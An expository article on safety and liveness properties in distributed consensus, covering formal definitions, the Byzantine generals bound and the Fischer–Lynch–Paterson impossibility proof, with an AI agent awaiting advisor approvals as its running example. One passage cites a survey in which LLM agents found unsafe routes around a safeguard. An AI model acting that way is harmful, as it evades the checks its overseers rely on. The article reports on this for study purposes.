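# Safety and liveness tradeoffs in Byzantine fault-tolerant consensus

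## Safety, liveness and the problem of reaching agreement

Byzantine fault-tolerant consensus is the problem of getting a group of machines to agree on one decision when some of them may break down, stop responding or send false information. The problem comes from distributed computing, the study of machines that cooperate only by sending each other messages, and it arises in replicated databases, aircraft electronics and blockchains. The group should have both safety, meaning it never does anything wrong, and liveness, meaning it eventually does something. These aims conflict because the surest way to avoid a mistake is to wait for more confirmation, which may never come.

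A single decision-maker that relies on others faces the same tension. For example, an AI agent might have to ask seven advisors, human or AI, before each consequential act, such as wiring money or deleting a database. The agent acts once it has k approvals, a threshold its designers set beforehand, and does nothing by default until then. If k is five, wiring the money on four approvals violates safety. Waiting forever for a fifth violates liveness and results in a stall, a state in which nobody ever reaches a decision. Deciding against the payment is not a stall, because whoever requested it gets an answer.

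A safety property, in this technical sense, need not concern harm. "Never print the same page twice" and "never launch a missile without an order" are both safety properties.

### The two definitions

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety from liveness for programs in which several processes run at once. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In one of the paper's examples, a producer puts messages into a buffer that holds up to b messages, and a consumer takes them out. A safety property of this program is that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. An example of a liveness property is that a program given correct input will finish.

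These descriptions were informal. Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that a rigorous definition of safety followed in 1984, and that Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave one of liveness a year later in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution, which is one run of a system, as an infinite sequence of states. If the system halts, its last state repeats forever. A property P is a set of executions. Let σ and β stand for infinite sequences of states, α for a finite one, and σᵢ for the first i states of σ. σ ⊨ P means that σ belongs to P, and σ ⊭ P means that it does not.

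P is a safety property if and only if: ∀σ ( σ ⊭ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β ( σᵢβ ⊭ P ) )

P is a liveness property if and only if: ∀α ∃β ( αβ ⊨ P )

If an execution violates a safety property, the violation occurs by some finite point, and no continuation from there can undo it. A liveness property can still be satisfied by some continuation of any finite history, however long nothing good has happened.

This matters in practice to anyone who checks a system by reading its logs. A log is a finite history, and according to *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, by Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, a finite prefix of a run can always expose a violation of safety but never a violation of liveness. An auditor can point to the line where the agent wired money on four approvals, but no log can show that the agent will wait forever.

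Alpern and Schneider defend these definitions by arguing that nothing more permissive could be called liveness. If some finite history ruled out every acceptable continuation, that history would itself be a forbidden "bad thing", and the property would be partly a safety property. They also concede that nobody can prove a formal definition correct when the underlying notions of good and bad things have no exact meaning.

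### Every requirement splits in two

Alpern and Schneider's main theorem is that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The proof uses a little topology, which they credit Gordon Plotkin with suggesting. Each basic open set consists of all executions that share a given finite prefix. The closed sets are then exactly the safety properties. The dense sets, which meet every non-empty open set, are exactly the liveness properties, because a dense set contains some continuation of every finite prefix.

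Let P be any property and let C be the smallest closed set that contains it. Let L be the set of all executions except those that lie in C but outside P. P is then the intersection of C and L. C is a safety property by construction, so it remains to show that L is dense. If L were not dense, some non-empty open set would lie in C and outside P. Removing that set from C would leave a smaller closed set that still contained P, which contradicts the choice of C as the smallest.

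For the agent, let P be the requirement "act at some point, and not before the fifth approval". Then C is "never act before the fifth approval", which includes the executions in which the agent never acts. Those are the only executions in C that P excludes, so L is "act at some point", and the construction gives the same split that one would have made by hand.

In the same paper, Alpern and Schneider also show that, in any system with more than one possible state, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. The theorem alone is therefore weaker support for dividing properties into safety and liveness than it seems. The division is useful because the two require different proofs. To prove safety, one finds an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves. In this example, the invariant is "if the agent has acted, it had at least five approvals".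 To prove liveness, one finds a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of advisors who have yet to reply.

The argument for liveness assumes that every advisor eventually replies, an assumption the argument for safety does not need. Lamport found the same asymmetry in 1977. A proof of liveness has to exclude executions in which one process runs forever while the others never run, but these executions make no difference to safety.

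### Deadlines, and the protocol that does nothing

"Never act without five approvals" is a safety property, because an improper act happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. "Eventually act on whatever the advisors have approved" is a liveness property. If the fifth approval arrived a year ago and the agent has been idle since, it can still comply by acting tomorrow. But if the fifth approval never arrives, the agent can stay idle forever without violating the property. To rule out such a stall, its designers must also require that every request eventually receives a decision, whether to act or to decline.

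Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, wrote 30 such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what is always or eventually true. Their example is an automated financial planner made up of several agents. One safety property is that the agent handling transactions never invests before another agent has calculated the risk. A liveness property is that every user request eventually gets a response.

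A demand for progress becomes a safety property when it has a deadline. If a system must answer within 24 hours, a missing answer can be observed when the time runs out, and no later answer repairs the violation. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) traces this effect to the passage of time. A requirement that something good happen eventually is a classical liveness property, but a requirement that it happen within a fixed period has many of the characteristics of safety, because time passes whatever the system does. Most people who want an agent to make progress probably want it by some deadline. The theory still uses the weaker requirement that an answer come eventually, so a proof that this is impossible also rules out meeting any deadline.

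Safety is easy to guarantee when a system has no deadline for acting. An agent that never acts cannot act without approval, and a database that never commits a transaction cannot commit two of them in inconsistent order. Konnov, Lazić and colleagues (2016), in *A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification*, report as folklore among designers of distributed algorithms that a safe algorithm is trivial to build: "just do nothing". A tool that checks only safety may therefore certify a useless algorithm, so Konnov and colleagues built one that checks both safety and liveness, and used it to verify ten well-known fault-tolerant algorithms.

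Adding a 24-hour deadline rules out the agent that does nothing, but it still allows an agent that declines every request on arrival. This agent is hardly better, yet it always answers in time and never acts without approval. The remedy is to require the answer to depend on what the advisors said. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) addresses the corresponding problem for groups that choose between 0 and 1. It excludes the protocol that always chooses 0 by requiring that each value be the outcome in at least some circumstances.

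Researchers who evaluate AI agents have made a similar correction. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, uses the Safe Success Rate as its main measure. This is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking the safety property, so an agent that does nothing scores zero. In one of the studies, a safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, yet the Safe Success Rate was below 5% in most of the settings tested. Inaction was only part of the cause, since the agents also found other unsafe routes. The result comes from a single study, but it shows that a high rate of blocked actions can accompany little useful work.

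### Consensus

So far one agent has done all the deciding. Consensus concerns a group in which every member must decide, and decide alike. Nayak and Abraham (2019), in *What is Consensus?*, give each of n participants an input and say that a participant decides when it produces an output it cannot take back. A protocol must then meet three conditions:

- **Agreement:** no two correct participants decide on different values.
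- **Validity:** if all correct participants start with the same value, they decide on that value.
- **Termination:** every correct participant eventually decides.

Agreement and validity are safety properties, and termination is a liveness property. Seven advisors face the problem of reaching agreement when they must settle among themselves on one verdict, approve or reject, that any of them could then report. If an agent instead polls them separately and counts their replies, they don't have to solve this problem, because only the agent decides.

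Validity is a weaker requirement than majority rule. If six correct advisors favour approval and one correct advisor favours rejection, validity permits either verdict, as long as all seven give the same one. Definitions vary, however. *Consensus and Replicated State Machines* (Krzyzanowski, 2026), a glossary for a university course, defines validity as the requirement that some participant proposed the chosen value. This is adequate if participants can only crash, but too weak if they can lie. If six honest advisors favoured rejection and a dishonest seventh proposed approval, a verdict of approval would still count as valid.

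A stronger condition, which Nayak and Abraham call uniform agreement, also covers participants that decide and later fail. Suppose an advisor decides to approve, tells the agent, and then crashes, after which the other six decide to reject. This does not violate ordinary agreement, which covers only correct participants, but the agent may already have wired the money. Uniform agreement cannot be required of participants that lie, because they can claim any output.

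### Faults and delays

Whether a group can meet these conditions depends on how its members fail and how long messages take. In *The power of the adversary*, Abraham (2019) ranks the types of fault so that each includes the one before. A participant with a crash fault stops and sends nothing more, like an advisor whose server loses power. The crash can come halfway through a round of messages, so that three colleagues have heard from the advisor and three have not. A participant with an omission fault loses some messages without knowing it, as can happen with a faulty mail filter.

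A Byzantine fault is arbitrary misbehaviour. The standard example is equivocation, in which an advisor tells one colleague "approve" and another "reject". A software bug that causes inconsistent answers has the same effect as deliberate equivocation.

No protocol can tolerate unlimited faults, so designers choose f, the maximum number of faulty participants the protocol must tolerate. If participants cannot sign their messages, consensus despite f Byzantine faults requires n > 3f, where n is the total number of participants, so a group of seven can tolerate two faulty members.

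For delays there are three standard assumptions.

| Timing model | Limit on message delay | Example | What an hour's silence tells the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | A known limit | Every working advisor's reply arrives within an hour | The advisor is faulty |
| Asynchronous | No limit, though every message arrives in the end | Replies travel by a post that loses nothing and may take any length of time | Nothing |
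| Partially synchronous | A limit that is unknown, or that holds only from some unknown time on | Replies take under an hour once a network outage ends, and nobody knows when it will | Either the advisor is faulty or the outage continues |

In the asynchronous model, a participant cannot tell whether another has crashed or is running very slowly. Fischer and colleagues proved that no deterministic protocol in this model can guarantee a decision if even one participant may crash.

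Synchronous protocols assume that messages arrive within a known time limit. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, describes the tradeoff in choosing that limit. A ten-minute limit may always hold, but protocols that rely on it can spend long periods waiting. Protocols with a limit of a tenth of a second are quick, but a late message can lead them to break safety. The danger depends on the rule the agent follows. If the agent treats an hour without objection as consent, an objection that takes 61 minutes arrives after the money has gone. Under the five-approval rule, a late message can only delay the payment.

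Partial synchrony suits systems that usually deliver messages on time but sometimes fail to. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer introduced the model in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*. They showed that if a protocol solves consensus whenever messages become punctual at some unknown time, it never violates safety, even if messages never become punctual. Any violation would occur at some finite point, and every later message could then arrive on time. The protocol would have to solve consensus in that execution, which is impossible once safety has been violated.

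## Proofs about lying participants: the Byzantine generals and the n > 3f bound

The bound n > 3f comes from research on computers that back each other up. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) showed that three computers cannot always reach agreement if one is faulty and may send different information to the other two. Lamport recalls in a note on the paper that people had generally assumed three were enough.

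Two working computers can outvote a broken one only if they produce the same output, and for that they need the same input. A faulty sensor can report different values to different computers. Even if all the computers are connected to the same wire, some may read a weak signal as 0 and others as 1.

### The problem and its assumptions

In 1982 the same three researchers retold the problem as a story about an army besieging a city. Lamport explains in a note on the later paper that he had seen a less important problem become famous because it came with a story about philosophers at a table. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, a commanding general sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to n − 1 lieutenants. Some of the n generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors who may do anything. An algorithm must meet two conditions:

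- **IC1:** All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **IC2:** If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the commander's order.

IC1 corresponds to agreement and IC2 to validity. The generals communicate by "oral messages", whose contents are entirely up to the sender, so a traitor can misreport what another general said. There are three assumptions about the messages:

- **A1:** Every message arrives as the sender sent it.
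- **A2:** The receiver knows who sent it.
- **A3:** The receiver can detect that a message is missing.

An algorithm for one commander also works for a group in which everyone has an opinion. Seven advisors can take turns as commander, each sending an opinion to the other six. The honest advisors all end up with the same list of seven opinions, which records every honest advisor's opinion correctly. If they all apply the same rule to the list, such as majority vote, they reach the same verdict. A few traitors can change the result only if the honest advisors were almost evenly divided, in which case Lamport and colleagues argue that neither verdict could be called bad. A different bound applies to an agent that polls its advisors and decides alone.

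### Three generals and one traitor

Suppose there are a commander and two lieutenants, one of the three is a traitor, and the lieutenants tell each other what the commander ordered. Three scenarios lead to a contradiction.

| Scenario | Traitor | Order to Lieutenant 1 | Order to Lieutenant 2 | What Lieutenant 2 reports to Lieutenant 1 | What Lieutenant 1 reports to Lieutenant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
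| 1 | Lieutenant 2 | Attack | Attack | "Retreat" (false) | "Attack" |
| 2 | Commander | Attack | Retreat | "Retreat" | "Attack" |
| 3 | Lieutenant 1 | Retreat | Retreat | "Retreat" | "Attack" (false) |

In scenario 1, Lieutenant 1 receives an order to attack and hears from Lieutenant 2 that the order was to retreat. The commander is loyal, so IC2 requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. In scenario 2, Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages, so he cannot tell the scenarios apart and must attack in both.

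Lieutenant 2 likewise cannot tell scenario 2 from scenario 3, receiving an order to retreat and a report of an order to attack in both. IC2 requires Lieutenant 2 to retreat in scenario 3, so Lieutenant 2 must also retreat in scenario 2. One loyal lieutenant then attacks in scenario 2 while the other retreats, which violates IC1.

A more cautious rule, under which lieutenants retreat whenever the reports conflict, does not solve the problem. The lieutenants would agree in scenario 2, but in scenario 1 a single traitor could cancel a loyal commander's order by lying about it.

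Settling for approximate agreement does not help either. Suppose the commander names a time of attack, and loyal lieutenants need only attack within ten minutes of each other and, if the commander is loyal, within ten minutes of the time he named. Lamport and colleagues show that an algorithm for this task would also solve the original problem. The commander sends 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant whose time is 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one whose time is 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant with a time in between copies the other lieutenant's decision, or retreats if the other has not decided either. Two loyal lieutenants' times are at most ten minutes apart, so one cannot choose to attack while the other chooses to retreat. The algorithm would therefore let three generals solve the original problem, which is impossible.

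### From three generals to 3f

The impossibility result for three generals extends to larger groups by simulation. Suppose an algorithm let six generals cope with two traitors. Three generals could then run it by playing two roles each, with one playing the commander and a lieutenant and the other two playing two lieutenants each. A single traitor among the three would control only two of the six roles, which the algorithm tolerates by assumption. Each real lieutenant would obey the order that his two simulated lieutenants obeyed. The three generals would thus cope with one traitor, which is impossible, so the algorithm for six cannot exist.

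The same argument works for any f. Three generals can simulate up to 3f generals by dividing the roles so that each plays at most f of them. One real traitor then accounts for at most f simulated traitors. So no algorithm for 3f or fewer generals can tolerate f traitors, except in the trivial case of two generals, where there is only one lieutenant and so no possible disagreement between lieutenants.

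### A warning, and a stricter proof

Lamport and colleagues tell readers to be "very suspicious" of the three-scenario argument, although its conclusion is correct, because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results. One gap is that the argument covers only a single exchange of reports and doesn't rule out that further exchanges could expose the traitor.

Later work supported the warning. In *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, Lincoln and Rushby (1993) tried to verify by computer an algorithm that Thambidurai and Park had published with a proof. The algorithm was meant to tolerate extra simple faults, such as missing or visibly corrupt data, by leaving such data out of the vote. Lincoln and Rushby found that it could fail with five processors if the sender's data were visibly corrupt and one of the four receivers was Byzantine.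 The three working receivers report the error to one another, while the Byzantine receiver sends each of them a different, normal-looking value. Each working receiver discards the error reports and is left with only the Byzantine receiver's value, so all three disagree. Lincoln and Rushby's first repair was also wrong, even though they had "proved" it correct by ordinary mathematics.

The 1980 paper had already given a rigorous proof of the bound, which holds even if the participants exchange messages forever. Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986) found a simpler proof in *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems*, which Lynch (1989) outlines in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*. The simpler proof is about consensus with inputs of 0 or 1.

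Suppose that three programs, p, q and r, reach consensus despite one Byzantine fault. Take two copies of each and connect them in a ring in the order p₀, q₀, r₀, p₁, q₁, r₁. Each copy is then connected to a copy of each of the other two programs, just as in a group of three, so it can run unchanged. Give each copy its subscript as input.

The programs were designed for groups of three, so their guarantees do not apply directly to a ring of six. But any two neighbours in the ring receive the same messages as they would in some group of three whose third member is faulty:

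1. For p₀ and q₀, this is a group in which p and q have input 0 and r is faulty. The faulty r sends p whatever r₁ sends p₀ in the ring, and sends q whatever r₀ sends q₀. Validity requires p and q to output 0, so p₀ and q₀ output 0 as well.
2. For q₁ and r₁, it is a group in which q and r have input 1 and p is faulty. By the same reasoning, q₁ and r₁ output 1.
3. For r₁ and p₀, it is a group in which q is faulty. Agreement requires r and p to give the same output, so r₁ and p₀ must do so too. But r₁ outputs 1 and p₀ outputs 0, which is a contradiction.

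The proof does not restrict the messages' contents or the number of rounds, so it covers every deterministic protocol with unsigned messages. It holds even if all messages arrive on time, so the bound also applies to less reliable networks. Random choices cannot remove the risk of failure. *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements* studies the highest probability of agreement that any protocol can achieve against worst-case faults. With three processors and one fault, that probability is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 62%, in one of the paper's models.

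### Four generals are enough

The bound would be less useful if coping with f traitors took far more than 3f + 1 generals. Lamport and colleagues show that 3f + 1 are enough by giving an algorithm, OM(m), where OM stands for "oral messages" and m is the number of traitors it can handle. In OM(0), the commander sends an order and the lieutenants obey it. For larger m, the algorithm has three steps:

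1. The commander sends an order to every lieutenant.
2. Each lieutenant relays that order to the other lieutenants, acting as commander in OM(m − 1).
3. Each lieutenant obeys the majority among the order received directly and the orders the others relayed.

A lieutenant who receives nothing records "retreat", and "retreat" can also serve as the result when there is no majority.

The table shows two runs of OM(1) with four generals. In run A, the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 3 is a traitor who tells the others that the order was to retreat. In run B, the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenants 1 and 2 to attack but Lieutenant 3 to retreat.

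| Run | Loyal lieutenant | Order from commander | Relayed by the others | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Attack | Attack (from 2), retreat (from 3) | Attack |
| A | 2 | Attack | Attack (from 1), retreat (from 3) | Attack |
| B | 1 | Attack | Attack (from 2), retreat (from 3) | Attack |
| B | 2 | Attack | Attack (from 1), retreat (from 3) | Attack |
| B | 3 | Retreat | Attack (from 1), attack (from 2) | Attack |

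Lieutenants 1 and 2 receive the same messages in both runs, so they still cannot tell whether the traitor is the commander or Lieutenant 3. With four generals they don't need to know, because attacking is correct in both cases. In run B, even Lieutenant 3 joins the attack, despite being ordered to retreat.

With two traitors, one round of relaying is no longer enough, because a traitorous commander may have an accomplice who relays different orders to different colleagues. OM(2) therefore checks each relayed order by running OM(1) on it.

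The proof is by induction on m. If the commander is a traitor, at most m − 1 of the lieutenants are. There are at least 3m lieutenants, more than OM(m − 1) needs to handle m − 1 traitors. All loyal lieutenants therefore get the same list of relayed orders and take its majority, which gives IC1.

If the commander is loyal, all m traitors may be lieutenants, which is more than OM(m − 1) can handle in general. A separate lemma covers this case by showing that OM(m) satisfies IC2 with k traitors whenever n > 2k + m. Removing the commander lowers n and m by one each, so the inequality still holds for the relayed orders, and every loyal lieutenant's relay arrives correctly. Loyal lieutenants outnumber traitors, so the majority is the commander's order. Setting k = m turns the condition into n > 3m.

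This proof has passed the kind of checking that Thambidurai and Park's failed. Bevier and Young published a computer-checked proof of the algorithm in 1990. Rushby's *Formal Verification of an Oral Messages Algorithm for Interactive Consistency* (1992) gave a second, which closely followed the argument in the 1982 paper.

The repeated relaying is expensive. Kshemkalyani and Singhal (2008), in *Consensus and Agreement*, give the total number of messages as:

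(n − 1) + (n − 1)(n − 2) + … + (n − 1)(n − 2)⋯(n − m − 1)

For a single order, four generals with one possible traitor need 3 + 6 = 9 messages. Seven generals with two possible traitors need 6 + 30 + 120 = 156, and ten with three need 3,609. Seven advisors who each take a turn as commander would send 7 × 156 = 1,092 messages before they could vote.

Later protocols need much less communication. *Modular Construction of a Byzantine Agreement Protocol with Optimal Message Bit Complexity* (Coan and Welch, 1992) describes one that also uses 3f + 1 processors, but whose total message bits grow only with the square of f. The number of rounds is harder to reduce. OM(m) takes m + 1 rounds, and Fischer and Lynch proved that any solution that tolerates m traitors must allow for at least that many.

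### Signed orders

The three-general argument depends on Lieutenant 2's false report in scenario 1. If orders carry unforgeable signatures, Lieutenant 2 cannot produce a retreat order with the loyal commander's signature. Lieutenant 1 can then tell scenario 1 from scenario 2, in which Lieutenant 2 does have a signed retreat order. Signatures also defeat the ring proof. In its first step, the faulty r may have to pass on statements from q₁ that q₁'s input is 1, but the real q has input 0 and never signed such a statement.

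Lamport and colleagues add this as assumption A4: nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message undetected, and anyone can verify a signature. Traitors may still forge one another's signatures. Their second algorithm, SM(m), works as follows:

1. The commander signs an order and sends it to every lieutenant.
2. A lieutenant who receives a properly signed order for the first time records it. Unless m lieutenants have already signed it, the lieutenant adds a signature and sends it to every lieutenant who has not signed.
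3. When no more messages can arrive, each lieutenant applies the same fixed rule to the set of recorded orders. If the set has one order, the lieutenant obeys it. If it is empty, the lieutenant retreats. For any other set, any rule will do as long as everyone uses the same one.

In scenario 2, each lieutenant now has two conflicting orders, both signed by the commander. So they know the commander is a traitor, and the fixed rule leads them to the same action.

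Traitors cannot make loyal lieutenants disagree by holding back a second order and showing it to only one of them in the last round, when it is too late to pass it on. An order that arrives in that round must carry the signatures of m lieutenants. A second order exists only if the commander is a traitor, so at most m − 1 lieutenants are traitors. At least one signer is therefore loyal and has already sent the order to everyone who had not signed it.

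SM(m) works for any number of traitors, although the problem is trivial unless at least two generals are loyal. But a group's vote is still unsafe if too many of its members lie. If four of seven advisors lie, signatures ensure that the three honest ones hold the same list of seven opinions, but the four false opinions can decide a majority vote. Lamport, in his note on the 1980 paper, accordingly gives 2f + 1 as the number of processors needed with signatures, which leaves the honest members in the majority.

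A signature proves who sent a message but not that its contents are true or recent. A traitor could present yesterday's signed order to attack again today, so Lamport and colleagues recommend numbering the orders. The method also depends on a known limit on delays. Without one, the n > 3f bound applies even with signatures, because a silent general may be loyal but have late messages.

Signatures need real cryptography only if participants may be malicious. If the only danger is random malfunction, a simple scrambling of the data is enough. Lamport complains in the same note that most people missed this. They rejected signatures as too expensive and built systems with 3f + 1 processors where 2f + 1 would have worked.

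### Silence and the default order

IC1 and IC2 restrict which orders the lieutenants may obey, but a traitor could also try to prevent any decision by sending nothing. The algorithms avoid this stall because assumption A3 lets a lieutenant detect that a message is missing, and the lieutenant then uses the default order, "retreat", in its place. Suppose that in OM(1) a traitorous commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and sends nothing to the other two. Lieutenants 2 and 3 each record "retreat" and relay it. All three lieutenants then hold one "attack" and two "retreats", so they retreat together.

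Any other fixed order would also satisfy IC1 and IC2. In the four-processor procedure of Pease and colleagues, a processor that misses a message picks a value at random and proceeds as if it had received that value. The choice of default matters because of its practical consequences. Treating a missing reply as a rejection makes sense for an agent about to wire money, but less sense for one deciding whether to shut off a leaking gas main.

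Detecting a missing message requires a time limit, which Lamport and colleagues derive from two further assumptions. Producing and delivering a message takes at most some known time μ, and no two working clocks differ by more than τ. If a sender is supposed to start a message at time T, the receiver can stop waiting at T + μ + τ. If μ is an hour and τ is five minutes, a lieutenant expecting a message sent at noon can stop waiting at 13:05. In SM(m), the wait grows with the number of signatures, because an order with k signatures has been sent k times. With m = 2, orders can carry three signatures, so the lieutenants may have to wait 3 hours and 15 minutes before acting.

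Late messages can break safety, as in other synchronous protocols. The receiver treats a loyal general's late message as missing, so the delay counts as one of the m faults the algorithm can tolerate. A network outage that delays many messages can cause more than m faults and leave loyal lieutenants obeying different orders.

### Worst cases and frequencies

The bound describes the worst case. With unsigned messages and n ≤ 3f, every protocol for three or more participants fails under some pattern of misbehaviour by f of them, but faults in practice may never follow that pattern. If participants can only crash and delays have a known limit, however, Kshemkalyani and Singhal list agreement as attainable for any f < n.

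The proof also gives no estimate of how often more than f participants will be faulty. This matters when choosing the size of a group, because adding members can make it less reliable. Five or six computers can tolerate only one Byzantine fault, the same as four, and Lincoln and Rushby point out that the extra computers bring extra faults. For example, suppose each computer is faulty 1% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more computers are then faulty about 0.06% of the time in a group of four, compared with about 0.15% in a group of six.

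## Proofs about silent participants: the Fischer–Lynch–Paterson theorem

The Byzantine generals' algorithms rely on a known limit on message delays. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1982 that without such a limit, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if one participant might crash, even if nobody lies.

The question came partly from databases, where several machines that carry out parts of one transaction must either all install its results or all discard them. Lynch (2025), in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, recalls that the three researchers tried both to find an algorithm and to prove that none existed. Some leading researchers could not quite believe the result and reviewed it several times. At the time, engineers were designing algorithms for the database problem and arguing informally that they worked. The theorem seemed to imply that those arguments were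 wrong.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem reads: "No consensus protocol is totally correct in spite of one fault." A protocol is totally correct in this sense if no two processes ever decide differently, if both 0 and 1 are possible decisions, and if some process decides in every admissible run. A run is admissible if at most one process crashes and every message to a working process eventually arrives. Fischer and colleagues make these assumptions:

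- Processes have no synchronised clocks, may run at any speed, and may receive messages late and out of order.
- No process can detect that another has crashed.
- Each process is deterministic, so its state and the message it receives fix what it does next.
- The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once.
- At most one process crashes, and nobody lies.

Some of these assumptions make the task easier than it is in practice. A process can send a message to all the others in a single step, so a crash cannot interrupt the broadcast halfway. Only one process has to decide, whereas a useful protocol would require every working process to decide. Because this easier version is impossible, the harder versions are impossible too.

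The theorem also requires only that both decisions be possible. Aspnes notes in *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* that this is much weaker than validity, because it requires no particular relationship between inputs and outputs. A group that approved payments only when a majority opposed them would satisfy this requirement. *On the Decidability of Distributed Tasks with Output Sets under Asynchrony* (2026) derives the theorem from a more general result, using only the facts that each run produces one output and that different runs can produce different outputs.

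### Three voters, one of them late

Suppose advisors A, B and C must settle by majority vote whether to approve a payment. A votes to approve and B votes to reject, so C's vote is decisive, but it has not arrived. C may have crashed or may just be slow. If C has crashed and the others keep waiting for its vote, they will never reach a decision.

They therefore need a rule for going on without C. Suppose B sends A a proposal to ignore C and treat the tie as a rejection. If the proposal reaches A before C's vote does, A announces a rejection. If C's vote to approve arrives first, A announces an approval. B and C accept whatever A announces.

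A can still cause a stall, although C no longer can. Suppose A receives one of the two messages and then falls silent. B and C can tell each other everything they sent, but they cannot find out which message reached A first. If they decide on approval, A may just be slow and may have already decided on rejection. Waiting longer does not help, because B and C cannot tell whether A has crashed, however long it stays silent.

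Adding a rule for continuing without A would only move the problem elsewhere. Fischer and colleagues use the term "window of vulnerability" for a period when the delay of one process can make the whole algorithm wait indefinitely. Designers of database protocols already suspected that every asynchronous protocol had such a window, and the theorem confirmed it.

### The proof

The proof assumes that some protocol is totally correct despite one crash, and derives a contradiction. The value 0 stands for rejection and 1 for approval. A configuration consists of the state of every process and all the messages in transit. In each step, a single process receives at most one message, changes its state and may send messages.

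A configuration is bivalent if the group could still decide either 0 or 1, depending on the order of later steps. It is 0-valent if only 0 remains possible and 1-valent if only 1 does. A configuration can be 1-valent before most processes can detect this. In the example, this happens as soon as C's vote reaches A before B's proposal does.

The proof also uses the fact that steps by different processes commute. If A and B each have a message waiting, delivering A's and then B's leads to the same configuration as delivering them in the opposite order.

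**Some starting configuration is bivalent.** If none were, some starting configurations would be 0-valent and others 1-valent, because both outcomes are possible. Changing one vote at a time leads from any starting configuration to any other, as in the chain 000, 100, 110, 111 for three voters. A chain from a 0-valent configuration to a 1-valent one must therefore include a 0-valent configuration right next to a 1-valent one.

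Suppose these are 100 and 110, which differ only in B's vote, and let B crash before taking any step. A and C must still decide. They receive the same messages in both cases, so they reach the same decision. A decision of 1 contradicts the assumption that 100 is 0-valent, and a decision of 0 contradicts the assumption that 110 is 1-valent.

**Any waiting message can arrive without settling the outcome.** Let X be a bivalent configuration and m a message waiting for process p. By the lemma, some sequence of steps from X ends with the delivery of m and leaves the system bivalent, though other steps may have to come before the delivery.

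Suppose instead that delivering m at any point would settle the outcome. The outcome would then be 0 for some delivery times and 1 for others. To see this, take any sequence of steps from X to a 0-valent configuration. If m is delivered along the way, the configuration just after delivery can still lead to 0, and by assumption it is not bivalent, so it is 0-valent. If m is not delivered along the way, deliver it at the end, where 0 is the only possible outcome. The same argument works for 1.

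Delivering m at once therefore fixes the decision at, say, 0, while delivering it after certain other steps fixes it at 1. If we take those other steps one at a time and check after each what delivering m would do, the result changes from 0 to 1 at some step s. Let X₀ be the configuration just before s and X₁ the one just after. Delivering m at X₀ leads to a 0-valent configuration, Y₀, and delivering it at X₁ leads to a 1-valent one, Y₁. There are two cases.

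1. *A process other than p takes step s.* The two steps then commute, so taking step s from Y₀ leads to Y₁. But only 0 is possible after Y₀, so Y₁ cannot be 1-valent.
2. *Process p takes step s.* Let p fall silent at X₀. The others must still decide, because p may have crashed. Let Z be the configuration in which one of them has just decided. Now let p wake up. The steps of p commute with everything the others did in the meantime. If p receives m, the system reaches a configuration that can also be reached from Y₀, so the outcome must be 0. If p takes step s and then receives m, the system reaches one that can also be reached from Y₁, so the outcome must be 1. Both outcomes are therefore possible after Z, although a process has already decided, and one of them would violate agreement.

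The example with three voters belongs to the second case. Process p is A, message m is B's proposal, and step s is the arrival of C's vote.

**Some schedule delivers every message, yet no process ever decides.** The schedule starts from a bivalent configuration, with the processes in a queue. By the lemma, the first process can receive its oldest waiting message while the system stays bivalent. If no message is waiting, the lemma also covers a step in which the process receives nothing. The process then moves to the back of the queue, and the procedure repeats forever. Every process keeps running and every message arrives, so the run is admissible. But no process ever decides, because a decision would rule out one of the two outcomes. This contradicts the assumption that the protocol is totally correct.

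No process crashes in this endless run, but the possibility of a crash matters because the protocol must be able to decide without p. A protocol that waits for every vote always decides if no process crashes, but stalls if one does. A protocol that can continue without any single process avoids that stall, but it can run forever without deciding even when every process works.

### Which assumptions matter

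This theorem has several independent proofs, which is reassuring because plausible proofs about consensus have turned out to be wrong. In *Time Is Not a Healer, but It Sure Makes Hindsight 20:20*, Gafni and Losa (2023) mention one by Völzer that other researchers have checked by computer, and add a simpler one of their own.

Gafni and Losa's proof uses a system in which processes work in synchronised rounds and never crash, but in each round the network may drop some or all of the messages from one process, not necessarily the same one each time. They show that, with three or more processes, consensus is possible in this system only if it is possible in the asynchronous one. In their endless run, the outcome at every round depends on a single process. The group would decide one way if every message arrived from then on, and the other way if all of that process's messages were dropped. Dropping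 the right messages from that process always leaves the outcome dependent on some process in the next round. However, if at least one of the affected process's messages had to arrive in each round, a known protocol would solve consensus.

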